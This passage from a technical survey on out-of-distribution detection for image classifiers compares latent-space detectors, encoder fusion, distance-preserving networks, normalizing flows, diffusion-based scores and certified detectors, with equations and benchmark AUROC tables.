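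The detector is still latent-only, because it computes all three measurements from the 512 compressed numbers. A detector that used more layers would be latent-only too. The averaged outputs of all four stages of a standard ResNet-18 have 64 + 128 + 256 + 512 = 960 numbers, while the image has 150,528. Within a linear region, an image can still move in at least 149,568 independent directions without changing any of the 960. The additional layers cannot make the best possible detector worse, but the fourth section's ceiling applies to the combined vector as it did to z.

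Combining different encoders has the same limit, but it can make up for large weaknesses in a single encoder. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, fits density models to the latent vectors of CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet-50. The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. In the last column, blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images count as OOD, though some benchmarks don't treat them that way.

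| Encoder | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| All three combined | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

DINOv2's training makes its latent vectors insensitive to corruption, which helps it recognise objects but leaves little trace of blur or noise in the vectors. The combination converts each encoder's density into a p-value and flags the image if the smallest is low enough. Bhuyan proves that this detects at least as many OOD images as any single encoder at the same threshold, but it also raises the false-alarm rate. Three independent tests at 5% each give 14% false alarms, so keeping the total at 5% requires running each test at 1.7%. This stricter threshold helps explain why the combination is slightly worse than the best encoder in every column, though it avoids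 the severe failures.

Joining the vectors worked less well. A single density model for all 3,328 numbers reached 0.617 on CIFAR-100. A larger one, with more than twice as many parameters as the separate models combined, reached 0.895. Additional information can be hard to use, as the previous section's results on high dimensions also suggest.

### Encoders that preserve distances

Another approach trains the encoder not to lose the differences in the first place. The two-sided Lipschitz condition requires constants c > 0 and L such that, for all images x and x′ in some set,

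$$c\,\|x-x'\|\le\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The upper bound prevents small changes in the image from causing large changes in z. The lower bound prevents different images from sharing a latent vector. It is the condition from the sixth section, applied to all pairs of images rather than only to pairs of an ID and an OOD image.

Two methods from 2020 made this idea popular. DUQ, by van Amersfoort and colleagues, bases the network's confidence on the distance between z and a centre for each class. A training penalty keeps the confidence from changing too quickly or too slowly as the image changes. SNGP, by Jeremiah Liu and colleagues, limits the weights of a residual network, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input. If g stretches distances by at most a factor c < 1, then

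$$(1-c)\|x-x'\|\le\|x+g(x)-x'-g(x')\|\le(1+c)\|x-x'\|.$$

SNGP also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with the distance from the training vectors.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.9 and eight blocks, the network could shrink one distance by a factor of 100 million and stretch another by a factor of 170. The guarantee also fails wherever a layer reduces the number of dimensions, because no continuous encoder with fewer outputs than inputs can satisfy the lower bound for all images. Lewis Smith and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the theory behind these penalties relied on conditions that do not hold in practice. They argued that the penalties preserve differences in the coarse, slowly varying part of an image, which would explain why the methods often work. In a 2022 comparison, Postels and colleagues found that such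 methods detect OOD images well, but their uncertainty estimates are poorly calibrated when the data shift.

Later methods fit Gaussians to the latent vectors of such networks. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) says that these methods prevent arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data, but that they assume a Gaussian shape and need a separate threshold for each dataset. The protection also applies only to images whose latent vectors are far from those of the training data. If the encoder is linear and reduces dimensions, adding a vector from the encoder's null space to a training image can move the image arbitrarily far without changing its latent vector z.

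Even a perfect distance-preserving encoder would preserve pixel distances, so it would still have the problem that the stripes illustrate. Teacher-guided training, described in the third section, avoids this because the encoder learns to retain another network's features instead.

### Density models that keep every dimension

A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns an image into a latent vector of the same size. The designer trains it so that the latent vectors of ID images follow a standard Gaussian. The density of an image is then

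$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det J_f(x)\right|,$$

where J_f is the matrix of derivatives of f. The last term, the volume term, corrects for how much the network stretches or shrinks space around x. Because the map is invertible, it leaves the total variation distance between P and Q unchanged. Flows therefore offer a test of whether keeping everything is enough.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the flow model Glow (see the fourth section) and measured densities in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

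| Training images | New ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a gap of 1.07 bits per dimension means the model gives a typical house-number image about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A detector that flags images with low density would do worse than chance. Nalisnick and colleagues also found this effect in two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and variational autoencoders. The effect is not symmetric, since a Glow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

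In Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model, the latent density alone was slightly lower for images of house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term reversed the order. That term is not the whole cause, because flows with a constant volume term failed in the same way. Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the failure of those flows by the means and variances of the two datasets.

A simple example shows how variance can have this effect. Suppose a model predicts each of the 3,072 numbers in an image from its neighbours, and the prediction errors for ID images are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1. Images of house numbers are smoother, so suppose their errors have a standard deviation of only 0.5. The smaller errors raise the log-density by an average of 0.375 nats (about 0.54 bits) per dimension, even though no ID image is ever that smooth.

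### Why the densities mislead

Researchers disagree about what this failure means. One explanation is that the density is correct but is the wrong quantity to test. In the simple model, the sum of squared errors is 3,072 for an average ID image, with a standard deviation of 78, and 768 for an average house-number image. The single most likely image has no errors, but practically every ID image is far from it. Nearly all the probability lies in a region called the typical set. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) note that this set need not coincide with the region of highest density. They take the success of their own test as a sign that a failed density test does not prove the model wrong.

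A typicality test flags inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applied one to batches of images. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, but only 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. The test is weaker on single images, and it shares the blind spots of density described in the fourth section.

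Another measure of typicality is the length of the flow's latent vector, which for a standard Gaussian in d dimensions is almost always near √d. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, object that length alone discards too much information. In 3,072 dimensions, a vector with one entry of 55.4 and zeros elsewhere has the typical length, but its largest entry is far larger than a typical sample would contain.

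Osada and colleagues use the whole vector instead, by running the flow forwards and then backwards. In theory this returns the original image, but rounding creates errors, which the flow can amplify where it stretches space strongly. To enlarge the errors of atypical images, the method shifts each latent vector by an amount that grows with the difference between its length and √d. They report an average AUROC above 0.95 on ImageNet. Their theory is suggestive at best, because the inequality they cite only limits how large the error can be and does not show that OOD images have large errors.

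Zhang and colleagues reject the typical-set explanation. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, a sequence of 100 heads isn't typical, but it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails. Replacing one of those typical sequences with the 100 heads gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, so they consider it arbitrary to call the 100 heads unfamiliar. Most people would still be suspicious of 100 heads because a two-headed coin is a plausible alternative. That is an assumption about Q, which the typical-set explanation makes without stating it.

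Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the failure to estimation error. If CIFAR-10 and house numbers do not overlap, as they assume, the true density of a house number is zero, and any model that gives it a high density is wrong. They calculate that even a small error can make detection fail. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID images and 10,000 OOD images, and a model gives the OOD images 1% of its probability in total. Each OOD image then has a probability of one in a million and each ID image 0.99 in a million, so the model ranks every OOD image as more familiar than every ID image. Yet it generates valid images 99% of the time, and its average log-density on ID images is only 0.01 below the true value.

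Another explanation is that neighbouring pixels have similar values in nearly all pictures, so a flow can reach a high density by learning these local correlations without learning what the objects are. Smooth pictures of anything then receive high densities. Serrà and colleagues similarly argue that simple images are easy to predict, and they correct for this by comparing the density with the size of the compressed image file. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Schirrmeister and colleagues that supports a role for local structure. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods, with fully connected layers, and detection improved on difficult pairs of datasets even though the densities of ID images got worse.

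The explanations based on estimation error and local correlations are compatible, since local correlations would explain why models overestimate the density of smooth images. The typical-set explanation is harder to reconcile with them, because it requires house numbers to have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution. But a typicality score may be useful whichever explanation is right, because OOD images with overestimated densities are still unusual.

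### Diffusion models

Most recent detectors of this kind use diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from ID images. The detector adds noise to a new image, uses the network to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. Noise, rather than an encoder, discards information from the image, and the network fills it in based on its training on ID images.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show exactly when this score fails. Let E_P and E_Q be the smallest average squared errors that any denoiser could reach on ID and OOD images. If the network is the best possible denoiser for P, its average error on OOD images exceeds that on ID images by

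$$\underbrace{E_Q-E_P}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{\frac{\beta^4}{\alpha^2}\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big\|\nabla\log p_t-\nabla\log q_t\big\|^2}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

Here α and β are the weights of the image and the noise, and p_t and q_t are the densities of noisy ID and OOD images. The mismatch is the extra error from using a denoiser made for the wrong distribution, and it is never negative. The difficulty term is negative if OOD images are easier to denoise than ID images, and it can outweigh the mismatch.

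For example, suppose pixels are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 in ID images and 0.1 in low-contrast OOD images, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The best ID denoiser halves every noisy value. Its average squared error per pixel is 0.50 on ID images but only 0.25 on OOD images. A denoiser made for the OOD images would have an error of 0.01 on them, so the mismatch adds 0.24, but the OOD error is still lower than the ID error because the OOD images are so much easier to denoise.

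In a second example, the OOD images are halfway between two groups of ID images. ID values are −1 or 1, and OOD values are 0. When the noise has a standard deviation of 2, a noisy value gives little evidence of which group it came from, so the denoiser's output is usually near 0. The average squared error is 0.80 for ID values and 0.17 for OOD values. When the standard deviation is 0.5, the group is usually clear, and the errors are 0.07 for ID values and 0.64 for OOD values. Whether ID or OOD images have the larger error therefore depends on the noise level. Javid and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also prove that the denoiser's remaining uncertainty about the original is on average higher for OOD images at every noise level.

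That uncertainty is proportional to how strongly the denoiser's output responds to small changes in its input. DUO measures this response in a middle layer, using 32 random directions, and adds it to the reconstruction error. The theorem covers only the output of a perfect denoiser, so only experiments support using a middle layer. To avoid needing OOD images for this choice, DUO uses the layer that best separates ID images from their rotated and flipped copies, which is again a guess about Q. The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the average over 12 pairs of datasets, and the time per image.

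| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Faces | Average of 12 pairs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.642 | 0.817 | 3.62 |
| Remaining uncertainty (EigenScore) | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.873 | 0.838 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.872 | 0.897 | 0.28 |

DUO comes close to or exceeds the better of the other two scores in each of these pairs. It still performed poorly when CIFAR-100 was the ID data, with AUROCs of 0.657 on CIFAR-10 and 0.544 on faces.

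Jaziri and colleagues also use more than the reconstruction error. Their method, DISC, compares the image with its reconstruction at many noise levels and by several measures. With butterflies as the ID data, structural similarity separated upside-down and partly covered pictures, while a perceptual distance better separated some other datasets. They report that DISC matches or beats existing detectors and can also identify the type of OOD image.

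Detectors that read pixels are not generally better than latent-only ones. Bhuyan compares published results for several diffusion methods with latent scores. LMD hides parts of an image in a checkerboard pattern and measures how well a diffusion model fills them in. Projection Regret measures how much a diffusion model changes an image when it moves the image towards the ID data, and corrects for the background. The AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data are as follows.

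| Detector | Reads | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | Image | 0.992 | 0.607 |
| Projection Regret | Image | 0.993 | 0.775 |
| Neighbour distance, CLIP | Latent vector | 0.930 | 0.911 |
| Neighbour distance, DINOv2 | Latent vector | 0.978 | 0.976 |

The two image-based methods are slightly better on house numbers, whose overall appearance is different, and much worse on CIFAR-100, whose pictures differ mainly in the objects they show. Such figures vary between papers, and Javid and colleagues measured only 0.821 for LMD on house numbers. DINOv2 computes its latent vector from the same pixels, so the vector cannot contain information that the image lacks. DINOv2's advantage comes from a much larger training set, from which it learned to represent objects in a way that a simple distance can use. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the same neighbour distance fell to 0.867.

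### Certificates in image space

None of the detectors above comes with a guarantee that it will catch unfamiliar images. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtain one by fitting two densities directly to the pixels, p_in for ID images and p_out for a broad collection of other images. Each is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. The network's usual class probabilities apply where p_in is much larger, and equal probabilities for all M classes apply where p_out is much larger. If both kinds of image are equally common, the final confidence in any class is at most

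$$\frac1M\left(1+(M-1)\,\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}\right).$$

The Gaussians in p_out are all wider than those in p_in, so the ratio p_in/p_out goes to zero as x moves away from the data. This argument doesn't depend on the neural network, so the bound also holds for ReLU networks.

The theorem states that the confidence is at most (1 + ε)/M if the distance from x to the nearest training image is at least

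$$A+\frac{\theta}{\sqrt\Delta}\sqrt{\log\frac{(M-1)\,a}{\varepsilon\, b}},\qquad \Delta=\frac{\theta^2}{\sigma^2}-1.$$

Here σ and θ are the widths of the relevant narrow and wide Gaussians, a and b depend on their heights, and A depends on the distances between their centres and the nearest training image.

In this theorem, "far" means far in pixel space, where a direction counts more the less ID images vary along it. Some directions can count up to 1,000 times as much as others. Random noise is far away because it varies strongly in fine detail, where photographs vary little. A photograph of a new kind of animal may be no farther away than a photograph of a familiar one.

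The required distance can be large in high dimensions. Suppose that p_in and p_out are single Gaussians with the same centre and widths of 1 and 2, and that there are ten classes. To be guaranteed a confidence of at most 11%, an image made up of one number must be at least 3.7 from the centre. For an image of 3,072 numbers, the minimum distance is 75. ID images of that size are typically 55 from the centre, and an OOD image at a distance of 60 would have no guarantee.

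Meinke and Hein also bound the confidence throughout a ball around an image. For each of 200 noise images, they computed the largest ball in which their method guarantees a confidence of at most 1.1/M. For each detector, they then searched every ball for the image it scored as most in-distribution. The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

| Detector | Random noise | Worst image in the ball | CIFAR-100 |
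|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.873 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.828 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.953 |
| Training against such searches (ACET) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.869 |
| Meinke and Hein's method | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.942 |

The Mahalanobis distance on the latent vector detected all the random noise, but in every ball the search found an image that ranked as more familiar by this distance than a typical CIFAR-10 picture. The certified method lost almost no accuracy, with an error rate of 5.8% instead of 5.6%. Its good result on CIFAR-100 is not certified and relies on a collection of 80 million small images that stands in for Q.

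Later methods guarantee low confidence throughout small balls around natural OOD images. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) introduced GOOD, which trains a classifier to have this guarantee by passing intervals through the network. For instance, if pixel x₁ is within 0.01 of 0.5 and pixel x₂ is within 0.01 of 0.3, then a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ must have a value between 0.67 and 0.73. The next layer uses this interval to compute its own. The guarantees carried over to OOD datasets that GOOD had not trained on, with almost no loss of accuracy. ProoD, from *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), combines an ordinary classifier with a separate certified network that distinguishes ID from OOD images. Forcing that network's final weights to be negative also removes the high confidence far from the data.

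A certificate of this kind can rule out some collisions even when the score depends only on the latent vector. If the confidence is provably low throughout a ball around an X-ray, no image in that ball can have the same latent vector as a photograph that the network classifies confidently.

Interval methods need special training, whereas randomized smoothing works with any network. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and averages their scores. The noisy copies of two nearby images have similar distributions, so their average scores must also be similar. For example, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the distributions for two images 0.25 apart have a total variation distance of 0.20, so an average score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.20. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues,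 2023) uses a diffusion model to clean the noisy copies and certifies the detector without additional training. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) certifies a classifier that may abstain, and computes how much an image can change before the classifier might give a different answer without abstaining.

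These certificates cover small changes to an image the designer already has, so they do not bound the miss rate on a new OOD dataset. When an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, certified detectors could not yet compete with detectors trained on attacked images, according to *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022).
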